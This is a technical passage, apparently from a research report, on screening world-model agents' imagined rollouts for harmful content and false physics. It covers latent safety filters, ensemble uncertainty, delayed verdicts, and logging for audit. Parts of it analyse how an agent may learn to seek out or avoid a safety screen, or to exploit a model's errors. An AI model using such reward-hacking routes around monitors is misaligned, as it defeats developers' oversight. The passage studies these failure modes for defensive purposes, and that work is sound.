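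Even the lower figure is too many images for a classifier to screen. At a sixth of a second per image, LlavaGuard would need about four years for 750 million images. For 48 billion it would need about 250 years, or about 10,000 times the length of the training run.

### Decoding a sample

Developers can still decode some of the states into images and run an ordinary image classifier on them. This requires no new labels, and Dreamer already has a decoder. If they decode one state in 10,000, classifying the resulting 4.8 million images with LlavaGuard takes about 222 GPU-hours, compared with 214 for the whole training run.

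Coverage is then 0.01%, so the sample can't keep harmful states away from the policy. The developers can only use it to estimate how common they are. If none of the 4.8 million images is harmful and the classifier makes no mistakes, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than one state in 1.6 million is harmful, which still allows for up to 30,000 harmful states in the run.

A classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 48,000 false alarms on the sample, while a problem that affects one state in a million would add about five correct flags. People would have to look through tens of thousands of pictures to find those five. Sampling therefore works best for problems at least as common as the classifier's errors. It should also continue throughout the run, since reward can make a rare glitch common.

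A screen for harmful content works best when it samples one state from each of many rollouts, because neighbouring states in a rollout are similar. A screen for false physics needs all 15 states of a rollout, in order.

DreamerV3's Minecraft images are 64 pixels square, so a catch rate measured on photographs may not apply to them. Developers can answer some questions without the images, though, because the agent's inputs also include its health, hunger and breath levels and a count of every item it carries. The decoder learns to reconstruct these numbers too, so a simple rule could flag any rollout in which the predicted health drops sharply.

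Some world models have no decoder. Wang and colleagues describe a family of models, including the game-playing system MuZero, that learn to predict only rewards, values and whatever else planning requires. To view such a model's imagined experience as images, developers would have to train a decoder separately, and that decoder could show only the information kept in the latent states.

### Classifiers that read latent states

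A small classifier can screen latent states directly, without images. In the Minecraft version of DreamerV3, the largest part of each state is a list of 8,192 numbers. A network that first reduces these to 128 needs about a million multiplications per state. At 62,000 states a second, that is under 1% of the peak speed of the processor used for training. The classifier could therefore check every imagined state, but a 1% false alarm rate would produce 480 million false alarms.

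People can't label latent states by reading them, so the labels have to come from recorded frames. The world model encodes each frame into a latent state, which gets the frame's label. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) used failure labels from a simulator that had access to the true state of the scene. For harmful content, an image classifier could supply the labels instead. LlavaGuard could label a million frames in about 46 GPU-hours.

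*SafeDreamer* (2023) is an early example of this approach. It builds on DreamerV3 and, as *FOSP* (2024) explains, adds a part that predicts a cost from the latent state. The cost is a number that the training environment assigns to unsafe events such as collisions. The policy then learns to earn reward while keeping the cost low. In the usual form of this technique, the Lagrangian method, training multiplies the predicted cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight whenever the cost is above its limit. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost from camera images alone on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, but had to train separately for each task.

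SafeDreamer steers the policy without removing anything from its experience, so the policy still visits unsafe imagined states and learns to avoid them. That is a sensible way to teach a robot about collisions, but it wouldn't satisfy a developer who wants to keep certain content out of training.

Researchers in robotics have developed a related tool, the latent safety filter, which checks each action a robot proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a failure classifier on latent states, either together with the world model or afterwards. It then uses imagined rollouts to find the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, write the calculation as

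V(zₜ) = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ℓ(zₜ), maxₐ V(zₜ₊₁)}.

Here ℓ is the classifier's score, which is negative if the robot has already failed, and zₜ₊₁ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum picks the best available action, the minimum keeps the lowest score along the way, and γ is slightly below 1. A car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't crashed yet, so ℓ is positive, but no action can prevent the crash, so V is negative. A screen that uses V can flag a rollout several steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

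A classifier of this kind enforces only the policy it was trained on. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this limit by letting the user supply a picture of the situation to avoid. The filter then treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the picture exceeds a calibrated threshold. A developer could add a new category this way without labelling anything, provided that the latent states keep whatever makes the picture objectionable.

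### What the latent state leaves out

That proviso can fail badly. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested it in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. The camera can see an orange block placed at random in the maze, but the block's location can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards.

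Mootz and colleagues built three filters. The first is a classifier that reads the latent states of an ordinary world model. The second reads those of a world model that was also trained to predict the safety labels. The third reads the output of a separate encoder, which takes the same camera images but was trained on the safety labels alone. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazards, then compared how the filters otherwise behaved.

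They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter passes the test if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| What the classifier reads | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
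| Ordinary world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 0% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 72% |

(For the last column, the separate encoder used a slightly different classifier, trained along with it.) Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder reduced the collision rate to about 7%.

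The ordinary world model's latent states left out the block, so they were almost identical for the two scenes in a pair. As a result, its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. A better classifier could not have fixed this, because any classifier that reads only the latent state and the action has to treat two situations with the same latent state alike.

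Mootz and colleagues measure this using only labelled recordings. They group similar latent states and actions. If a group contains 90 safe moments and 10 hazards, a filter that gives the whole group one verdict can refuse the 10 hazards only by also refusing the 90 safe moments. The overlap is the share of all safe moments that fall into such mixed groups. It was 96% to 97% for the ordinary world model and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. The exact values depend on how fine the grouping is, but the separate encoder also had less overlap with coarser and finer groupings.

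The result is worse for imagined experience than the table suggests. The separate encoder works because it reads the camera image, which an imagined state doesn't have. Developers could decode the state into an image, but that image can't show a block that the latent state doesn't contain. Only the designs in the first two rows are available for imagined rollouts. SafeDreamer is an example of the second, which did little better than the first.

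The evidence comes from one maze and one kind of world model, and the researchers trained each of the first two designs only once. Unlike Dreamer, their world model was not trained to reconstruct images. It learned to predict its own next latent state, so its training did little to make it retain details such as an orange block. Dreamer's decoder encourages the model to retain such details, but a small or distant hazard might still be lost because it contributes few pixels to the reconstruction error. Developers can check by running the scene-pair test on their own world model.

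Like Cao and colleagues' threshold, the 2% limit on accepted hazards may stop holding when the policy changes. Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on data from random actions and leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

### Real states in training, invented states in use

The classifier was trained on latent states that the encoder computed from real observations. During an imagined rollout, it classifies states that the world model predicted, and those can be wrong even if the encoding keeps everything that matters.

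Seo and colleagues give an example with a simulated car that must stay out of two areas, one of which it never enters in the recordings. When the car drives into that area in imagination, the world model has no data to base its prediction on, and it predicts that the car jumps to a safe spot elsewhere. The classifier correctly labels that state safe, although the action that led to it would have been a failure in reality. Decoding the state into an image wouldn't help, because the image would also show the car in a safe place.

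Seo and colleagues argue that this is typical, because world models tend to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking ones. A screen therefore has to examine both a state and the step that led to it. In a version of the car test where the recordings contained no failures, they compared two filters that flag unusual data. The filter that used only the latent state detected 56% of the unsafe situations, while the one that also used the action detected 87%.

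A cost predictor inside the world model is especially vulnerable to this problem. Wang and colleagues warn that when one system both predicts the future and scores it, the two parts can fail together because they share data and representations.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to catch invented states is to train several networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent state. Their predictions should be similar where there is plenty of data, but each network extrapolates differently where there is none, so a large disagreement suggests that the prediction is a guess. The method needs no examples of unsafe behaviour.

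MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, is a well-known early method of this family, and Wang and colleagues list it as their representative defence against errors in a model's predictions. It lets the policy learn from imagined steps but lowers the reward for uncertain ones:

r̃ = r̂ − λu

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ scales the penalty. With λ = 2, a step with a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2 counts as 0.6. The policy learns to avoid places where the model is unsure, but a glitch with a predicted reward of 10 would still be worth visiting.

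In MOPO, u isn't strictly a measure of disagreement. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and u is the widest range that any of them gives. This mixes up ignorance with chance. If a robot drops a coin, every network can know perfectly well that heads and tails are equally likely, and u will still be high. Seo and colleagues separate the two by calculating

u = H(average of the K predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

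where K is the number of networks and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same fair coin toss, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is confident but they expect different outcomes, the first term is large and the second is small, so u is high.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm's own policy came from DreamerV3. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

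| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent classifier | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliarity alone, learned from successes | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| Latent classifier and MOPO's measure | 25% | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| Latent classifier and spread between the networks' average predictions | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |
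| Latent classifier and disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

Adding disagreement to the latent classifier cut failures from 30% to 20%, but meant overriding about five times as many actions. Using the spread between average predictions led to slightly fewer failures, but mostly by stopping the robot from finishing. Combining a classifier with a test for unfamiliarity worked better than using either alone. A 20% failure rate is still high, and Seo and colleagues say they can't guarantee zero failures.

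The researchers set the threshold from familiar recordings, much as Cao and colleagues set theirs from benign videos, so it limits false alarms but not misses. In the car test, the filter built with the calibrated threshold recognised 95% of unsafe situations. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the resulting filter recognised 43%.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm. If violent scenes are common in the recordings, the networks will agree about them, and the screen will let them through. It will flag harmless places that the recordings never showed, where developers often want the agent to practise.

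Agreement among the networks also doesn't mean that a prediction is right. Seo and colleagues point out that a world model can be wrong even in familiar situations. The networks in their method also read the same latent states, so if those states omit something, as in the maze with the orange block, none of the networks can account for it. The collisions would look random, and the entropy formula subtracts randomness.

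### Reading walls from a generator's hidden states

*Non-penetrating World Models*, published in November 2026, applies the idea of an internal classifier to false physics. Dai, Wu and colleagues studied six openly available video generators that respond to movement commands. They built 100 routes, each leading into a wall or a solid object, in scenes from Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. The generators received real frames up to shortly before the collision, then five seconds of commands to keep going.

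The researchers counted a violation if the camera went through the obstacle or the obstacle vanished. Five of the six generators produced violations on 77% to 95% of the routes. The sixth, WorldPlay2, did so on only 11%, but it often backed away from the obstacle when commanded to go forward.

They then tried three remedies. The simplest was a text instruction that named the obstacle, its direction and its distance, and told the camera to stop or slide along it. Another was a separate network that estimates depth from the finished frames and halts the camera when the way is blocked. The last was their own method, NoPeWorld, which uses a network with under two million parameters to read the generator's hidden states. It is similar in principle to the suspicion score that Cao and colleagues used for harmful content. The table shows the share of routes with a violation. The NoPeWorld results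 are for the version that reads the hidden states at the start of each new chunk.

| Generator | Unmodified | Text instruction | Depth network | NoPeWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 89% | 94% | 2% | 7% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 86% | 83% | 0% | 15% |
| Echo-WM | 86% | 86% | 2% | 3% |
| Evoke-Turbo | 77% | 80% | 4% | 30% |
| Hy-Nomas | 95% | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| WorldPlay2 | 11% | 9% | 1% | 1% |

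The text instruction made almost no difference, although it contained exact information about the obstacle. The depth network left the fewest violations, an average of 10% compared with 16% for NoPeWorld, but it can only halt the camera. In the game engine, a person who walks into a wall at an angle slides along it. NoPeWorld reproduces some of this sliding because it considers 34 possible movements, including stops and turns, and picks the safe one closest to the command. On LingBot-World 2.0, where a route takes 53.7 seconds to generate, the depth network added 14.7 seconds and this version of NoPeWorld added 9.9. Another version, which reads the hidden states left over from the previous chunk, added 0.7 seconds and was about as accurate on most of the generators.

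Unsafe moments were much easier to detect from the hidden states than from the images. Dai and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different inputs and measured how often it scored a randomly chosen unsafe moment above a safe one. It did so 97% of the time from the hidden states, 85% from the compressed image latents and 58% from the pixels. Guessing from how much of the video had passed gave 79%, because collisions tend to come late. The hidden states gave only a short warning. The score from them fell to about 83% for a collision one chunk (0.75 seconds) further ahead, and for two chunks ahead the network did no better than a guess based on timing.

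Dai and colleagues conclude that the generators encode the wall but don't use that information, probably because their training videos rarely show a blocked command. This seems to contradict the maze experiment, where the latent states had lost the block. The results probably differ because a video generator has to draw the wall in the next frame and so can't discard it. For Dreamer 4, the result suggests that a screen should read the hidden states of the network that predicts the next latent state, rather than the latent states themselves.

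The labels came from 729 videos in 44 scenes for which the game engine supplied the exact position of every surface. A developer with a Minecraft world model could get such labels from the game, but there is no equivalent source for a model trained on film of real streets. The labels may not have to come from the same kind of scene, though, because the network also worked on pictures from outside the game engine. On still images with fixed obstacles, violations by LingBot-World 2.0 fell from 67% to 19%, as judged by two language models that agreed well with human annotators.

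False alarms varied widely between generators. Across 50 routes with nothing in the way, the method changed at least one command on 4% of them with LingBot-World 2.0 and 92% with Hy-Nomas, although the camera rarely stopped early with either.

In these tests the commands came from a script, and no agent learned from the videos. If one did, the training code would have to record the action that the policy chose together with the outcome of the substituted action. The policy would then correctly learn that walking into a wall does not move it forward, but a false alarm would teach it that an open doorway is blocked. The method also covers only solid obstacles. An inventory that changes by itself, as in Dreamer 4, would need its own labels and network.

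### Testing a screen against recorded play

Developers can measure part of the gap between real and imagined states with the recordings they already have. Starting from step 10 of one of DreamerV3's recorded sequences, the world model can imagine the next 15 steps using the actions that the agent really took. Each imagined state then has a real counterpart, complete with an image and a label. If a latent classifier catches 90% of the unwanted moments among the real states and 60% among the imagined ones, the difference shows how much it loses when it moves into imagination. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

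The test covers only actions the agent has already taken, so it can't show what happens when the policy tries something new. It can show how the catch rate changes with rollout length, which helps in deciding how long rollouts should be.

Another kind of test is calibration, which Wang and colleagues use in their survey to represent the evaluation of a model's data, states and predictions. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. DreamerV3 could be tested this way, because its world model estimates at every step the chance that the episode will continue. In Minecraft, an episode ends when the player dies or after 30 minutes. If the model gives a 20% chance of death to 1,000 recorded moments, about 200 of them should end in death. If 400 do, the model underestimates the danger, and a policy trained inside it will learn to take risks that are more likely to kill the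 player in the real game.

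## Training while verdicts are still pending

A verdict that comes too late to protect a viewer can still protect an agent, because harmful frames affect the agent only through its training. The training code can store a finished rollout, leave it out of every update until the verdict arrives, and discard it if the screen flags it. This is an inference from the order of steps in a training loop, and Cao and colleagues didn't test it on an agent. It holds only for generated experience, because a physical robot's actions have consequences whether or not the robot learns from them.

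### Latency and throughput

DreamerV3's Minecraft run made about 3.1 million updates, or four a second, each on a batch of 1,024 recorded steps. At that rate, if a verdict takes two seconds, training can make eight more updates before it arrives.

Adding screens doesn't shorten this delay. More screens raise throughput, the number of verdicts per second, but each verdict still takes two seconds. Too few screens make the delay much worse, though. If every revisited step starts a rollout, training generates about 4,200 rollouts a second, and 8,300 screens have to run at once to keep up. With only 4,000, unchecked rollouts pile up, and after an hour a new rollout waits about 65 minutes for its verdict, or 16,000 updates. (If each recorded sequence starts only one rollout, about 130 screens are enough.)

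The delay depends on the screen. Cao and colleagues' video model checks a chunk in 0.32 seconds, a little longer than one DreamerV3 update, while their image detectors take 2.46 seconds, or ten updates. A small classifier that reads latent states can finish before the update happens. If a human reviewer takes a day, the agent trains for about 350,000 updates before the verdict arrives.

Recorded play is easier to hold back from training than imagined rollouts. DreamerV3's replay buffer holds nearly 11 hours of the run. Hafner and colleagues fill each batch with the newest sequences first and then with random older ones, so new play normally enters training almost at once. If developers held back each new step for ten minutes, only about 1.6% of a full buffer would be waiting at any time.

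### Waiting for every verdict

The simplest arrangement is to stop training until the verdicts arrive. This requires no change to the learning algorithm, and the policy always learns from its own current behaviour. If a verdict takes two seconds, however, each DreamerV3 update takes about 2.25 seconds instead of 0.25, and the nine-day run takes 81 days. At the video model's 0.32 seconds, the run takes about 21 days.

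Waiting for verdicts is more reasonable when worlds are slow to generate, as in Cao and colleagues' setup, where checking every chunk adds only about a sixth to the running time.

### Learning from slightly old rollouts

Training can also continue on rollouts that already have verdicts. The policy then learns from experience produced by a slightly older version of itself. Researchers call this off-policy learning, and the problem is much older than the idea of screening imagined worlds.

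Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, ran many copies of an agent in simulated environments and sent their rollouts to a central learner. By the time the learner used a rollout, its own policy could be several updates ahead. The learner therefore applied a correction called V-trace, which compares how likely each action is now with how likely it was when the agent took it. It replaces the critic's training target with

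vₛ = V(xₛ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻ˢ (cₛ cₛ₊₁ … cₜ₋₁) ρₜ [rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)].

Here V(x) is the critic's estimate for state x, and the sum runs over the next n steps. Both ρₜ and cₜ are the current probability of the action divided by its probability when the agent took it, usually capped at 1. If the old policy turned left half the time and the current one does so a quarter of the time, the ratio for a left turn is 0.5, so that step counts half as much. If the probability had instead risen from a quarter to a half, the ratio would be 2 and the cap would reduce it to 1. The cap keeps a few unusual steps from dominating the sum, but the critic then learns the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

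The table shows average final scores on five 3D tasks. In the right-hand columns, half of each batch came from a store of older rollouts, which made the experience more out of date.

| Task | No correction | V-trace | No correction, older rollouts | V-trace, older rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 | 31.3 | 2.8 | 34.5 |
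| Finding goals | 94.9 | 229.2 | 85.0 | 250.8 |
| Collecting fruit | 16.1 | 43.8 | 11.2 | 46.9 |

Older rollouts made every score worse without correction but slightly better with V-trace. The correction needs only the probability the agent gave each action when it took it, which takes little storage. DreamerV3's published learning rule has no such correction, so developers who hold back its rollouts would have to add one.

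Recent research on stale rollouts comes mostly from language models, where some answers take far longer to write than others and waiting for the slowest leaves processors idle. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) count separately the updates that pass while a model writes an answer and those that pass while the finished answer waits for training. A pending verdict would add to the second count. The researchers found that allowing older answers slowed early learning, most of all at a limit of eight updates, the largest they tested.

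Eight updates probably matter less in DreamerV3, which makes over three million updates, each changing the policy very little. Li and colleagues plotted the first 400 updates of a run. The number of updates is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, and Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own data. They weighted the delay during writing based on how much the model's probabilities for the words already written had changed.

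PACE discards the stalest answers when too many are waiting. It matched the accuracy of training that waits for every answer, with 47.1% less GPU time. The PACE paper also warns that discarding by age alone tends to remove the longest answers, which often belong to the hardest problems. A safety screen could create a similar bias if it sent doubtful rollouts to a slower second check. Those rollouts would be the oldest when their verdicts arrived, so an age limit would remove borderline situations from training even when the second check had approved them.

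V-trace has trouble with long rollouts because it multiplies one capped ratio per step, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRACE*. If each ratio shrinks the product by 1%, a reward 15 steps ahead keeps 86% of its weight, but a reward 1,000 steps ahead keeps about 0.004%. Looking only a few steps ahead avoids the shrinkage, but then the target leaves out a reward that comes at the end of a long task, and the critic has to pass that reward back over many updates. BRACE applies the ratios to a limited number of steps and counts the rest of the rollout without further correction. In tests on language models, it stayed stable with rollouts 50 updates old and ran each step 2.46 times as fast as waiting would.

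Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *COPC* that correcting the policy's update but not the estimates of later reward leaves part of the error in place. Strengthening one correction can help or hurt, depending on the strength of the other. Their method, which combines the two, kept its advantage with rollouts 64 updates old, at 1.7 times the speed of waiting. In a test on search tasks, most of the competing methods collapsed late in training, so a short trial of training with delayed verdicts could miss a problem.

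DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts are short enough that V-trace's shrinking weights should cause little trouble. Sessions of several minutes in an interactive world model are closer to the long language-model tasks and would probably need a method like BRACE. This comparison is an inference, since none of these experiments involved a world model.

### Restoring earlier weights

A bolder option is to train on every rollout immediately and keep copies of earlier weights. When a verdict flags a rollout, the code restores the weights from before that rollout's update, repeats the update without the rollout, and continues training. If the code restores everything that changed, the result contains no trace of the flagged material.

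A full restoration covers more than the policy. The critic also learns from imagined rollouts, and the optimizer, the part of the code that calculates each update, keeps running averages of earlier updates. With 200 million parameters and two such averages for each, a complete copy of DreamerV3 takes about 2.4 gigabytes. A strict restoration would also delete the 256 real steps the agent plays during eight updates, because a policy that had learned from flagged material chose the actions.

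The cost depends on how often the screen flags something. With a two-second verdict, each restoration throws away eight updates. If a share p of updates include a flagged rollout, training takes about 1 + 8p times as long. Even a low flag rate affects many updates, because each one uses 1,024 rollouts:

| Rollouts flagged | Updates that include one | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1.1 times as long |
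| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.8 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 6.1 times |
| 1 in 100 | nearly all | 9 times |

In the last row, training is as slow as waiting for every verdict, and a false alarm rate of 1% is enough to cause this. (The calculation treats flags as independent, but real flags would cluster and so affect fewer updates.) Restoring weights therefore suits a screen that rarely flags anything, or one that triggers a restoration only for the most serious material. It doesn't suit human review, because if a verdict takes a day, restoring the weights discards a day of training.

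When verdicts arrive a few updates late, holding rollouts back and correcting for their age looks like the best of these arrangements. It keeps flagged rollouts from affecting the weights, as waiting does, and its overhead hardly depends on the false alarm rate. For it to work, screening must produce verdicts as fast as training generates rollouts.

### What to do with a flagged rollout

Once a verdict arrives, the training code can drop the flagged rollout. It can also cut the rollout at the flagged state and use the critic's estimate for the rest, or cut it there and treat the flag as the end of the episode. Ending the episode can teach the policy to avoid the screen or to trigger it on purpose, as described above, and DreamerV3's λ-return shows how strong each effect is:

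Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁], with γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95.

Suppose the screen flags the state that follows step t. There are no rewards along the way, but the critic estimates that each state is worth 1 because of a reward further on. If the code uses the critic's estimate at the cut, the return is

0 + 0.997 × 1 × [0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1] = 0.997.

This is almost exactly what the critic predicted, so the policy hardly changes. If the code treats the flag as the end of the episode, cₜ is 0, so everything in the brackets drops out and the return is 0. Training then makes the action that led there less likely. One step earlier, the return is about 0.05, because λ gives most of the weight to the rest of the rollout. The critic's estimates for nearby states also fall, so the policy learns to avoid the flagged state and the states leading up to it.

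Suppose the agent loses 1 point at every step. The expected return from continuing is −1/(1 − 0.997), or about −333. If the flag ends the episode, the return is −1. That is about 332 points above the critic's estimate, so the policy learns to seek out flagged states. DreamerV3 divides this difference by the spread of recent returns when the spread is greater than 1, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

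| Treatment of the flag | Return with a later value of 1 | Return with −1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rollout | not used | not used |
| Cut, then use the critic's estimate | 0.997 | −333 |
| Cut and end the episode | 0 | −1 |

Even when ending the episode deters the agent, the strength of the deterrent depends little on how bad the flagged state was. In Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft setup, the agent earns 1 point for each of 12 items and gains or loses 0.01 for each heart of health. If its next item is 1,000 steps (50 seconds of play) away, that item is worth only 0.05 to it after discounting, so it loses little if flagged. An agent about to pick up a diamond loses much more, even if it is flagged for doing the same thing.

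Dropping rollouts can bias the policy. For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a busy road. Half the time it gets across, which is worth 1, and half the time it has a collision, which is worth 0 and which the screen flags. The shortcut is worth 0.5 on average, and the longer route is worth 0.8. If the code drops every collision, the robot learns only from the successful crossings, so the shortcut seems to be worth 1 and the policy takes it.

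Using the critic's estimate avoids this if the estimate is accurate. If the critic correctly estimates 0 for the collision, the shortcut averages 0.5 and the policy takes the longer route. But if the screen also removes every flagged state from the critic's training, nothing corrects the critic when it overrates those states. The code could instead cut the rollout one step earlier, at the last acceptable state. The policy would then learn nothing from the action that led to the flagged state, which can bring back the bias of dropping.

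If developers want to keep a kind of image out of training but don't object to the agent's behaviour, cutting the episode and using the critic's estimate of the remaining reward disturbs learning least. If they want the agent to avoid a situation, they should give it an explicit penalty, whose size they can choose, instead of relying on whatever reward it loses when the episode is cut.

### MOReL's halt state

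A method from 2020 uses such a penalty. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained agents from fixed datasets with a learned model of the environment. Their worry was that the policy would exploit the model's mistakes in places the data didn't cover. They trained four models on the same data and measured the largest difference between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

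If the difference exceeds a threshold, the action counts as unknown and the agent moves permanently to an extra state called HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. MOPO instead lowers the reward for uncertain steps and lets the rollout continue. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as the main difference between two otherwise similar methods.

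The permanent penalty removes an agent's incentive to get itself flagged. If κ is the largest loss possible in one step, no state can be worth less than HALT. In the example above, with κ = 1, HALT is worth −333, so even an agent that loses a point at every step gains nothing by going there. For an agent with a later value of 1, going to HALT lowers the return from 0.997 to −332, which strongly deters it. A harm classifier could send the agent to HALT in the same way, but its false alarms would then be just as strong a deterrent.

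Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated walking and running bodies, with five datasets of a million steps for each. MOReL had the best result in 12 of the 20 combinations of body and dataset, and the next best method in 5. On a separate benchmark of 12 tasks, scored so that random play gets 0 and an expert gets 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6. The methods differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show that halting is better than lowering the reward.

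Without HALT, the same approach at first did about as well as some earlier methods. On three of the four bodies, however, its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors in the model. Learning stayed stable with HALT. Developers who tested only the early rounds could have concluded that HALT was unnecessary.

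Kidambi and colleagues also derived a limit on how much halting can reduce performance. One term in that limit is proportional to the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the best possible policy would first enter an unknown region. With γ = 0.997, the term is 74% of its maximum if T is 100 and 5% if T is 1,000. Wrongly blocking a place far along the best route therefore does little damage, but wrongly blocking the only doorway out of the first room can ruin the training.

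### MBPO's short rollouts

Another way to limit the damage is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, in which the agent acts in the real environment and stores its steps. The learned model then starts from a random stored state and predicts only k steps ahead, following the current policy. The policy learns from these short rollouts, which are kept in a second store.

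The researchers worked out how far the policy's real return can fall short of the return in such rollouts. After combining two of their terms, the limit is

2r_max [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)].

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term because they contain more of the new policy's behaviour, but they increase the second because the model's errors add up. With γ = 0.99, the best length is about 11 steps if ε_m is 0.9 times ε_π, and about 70 if it is half of ε_π. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the best length by this formula is zero, which means not using the model.

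Even very short rollouts worked well. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, its policy-training method, did alone after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies even though the model was accurate enough at that length, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that returns in the model tended to be lower than real ones, whereas a policy exploiting the model's errors would be expected to get higher returns in the model.

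Short rollouts help with screening because dropping one wastes little. MBPO's second store is also a good place to hold rollouts until their verdicts arrive. MBPO's policy learner, SAC, can learn from actions that an older policy chose, so a delay of a few updates should do little harm.

Short rollouts have since become standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting them from real states and says that training often uses 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one once the model is reliable enough. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) drops the fixed length and lets rollouts run longer where the model is estimated to be accurate.

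*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this idea with MOReL's. Its method ends a rollout wherever the model is unreliable, which is equivalent to entering a halt state with a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. By the arithmetic above, a reward of 0 deters an agent that expects to gain points but attracts one that expects to keep losing them. Developers who borrow this design for a safety screen should first check whether their task's rewards are positive or negative.

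## Screening after the agent has been trained

Once training has ended, screening can no longer keep anything out of the agent's training. Developers can still examine whatever record they kept of its experience and test how it behaves. If they find a problem, they need to determine whether they can repair the agent without retraining it from scratch.

### What a log needs to contain

A developer who wants to look at an imagined rollout months later can store all of its states, or store just enough to generate it again. Generating it again takes four things:

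1. the starting context
2. the actions
3. the random seed, a number from which the computer derives all its random choices
4. the world model's weights at that moment

Running the same computation on the same inputs gives the same states. Recomputing the states from the log doesn't require the policy's weights, because the log contains the actions.

For the 48 billion imagined states of DreamerV3's Minecraft run, the two approaches differ enormously in size. DreamerV3 picks each Minecraft action from a single list. If that list has at most 256 entries, an action fits in one byte, and all the actions take 48 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Storing the 8,192 recurrent units of every state at two bytes each takes

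4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 0.8 petabytes (800,000 gigabytes).

The starting contexts need more care because DreamerV3's replay buffer keeps only the latest 5 million of the run's 100 million steps, so 95% of the recorded play is gone by the end unless somebody archived it. The images for the whole run take about 1.2 terabytes at 64 × 64 pixels and three bytes per pixel. The buffer also stores latent states, which the world model uses to resume a recorded sequence partway through, and these are overwritten with fresh ones each time the sequence is used in training. Reconstructing the contexts exactly therefore requires the latent states as they were at each update, and saving one for each of the 16 sequences in every update adds about 0.8 terabytes.

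### Rebuilding is easy in Dreamer 4 and hard in DreamerV3

The weights are the main obstacle in DreamerV3 because its world model changes at every update. One copy of the network's 200 million parameters takes about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, so saving a copy for each of the 3.1 million updates would take 2.5 petabytes, three times as much as storing the recurrent units directly.

Developers can use less storage by saving the complete training state every 1,000 updates, which takes about 7.5 terabytes, and rerunning the updates in between when someone requests a particular rollout. At four updates a second, a rerun takes at most about four minutes. It has to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, though, and graphics processors don't guarantee this by default. They may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, and these differences can grow from one update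 to the next. Developers could also skip the rerun and use the nearest saved weights, but this would show only roughly what the policy experienced, and they would have to measure the error.

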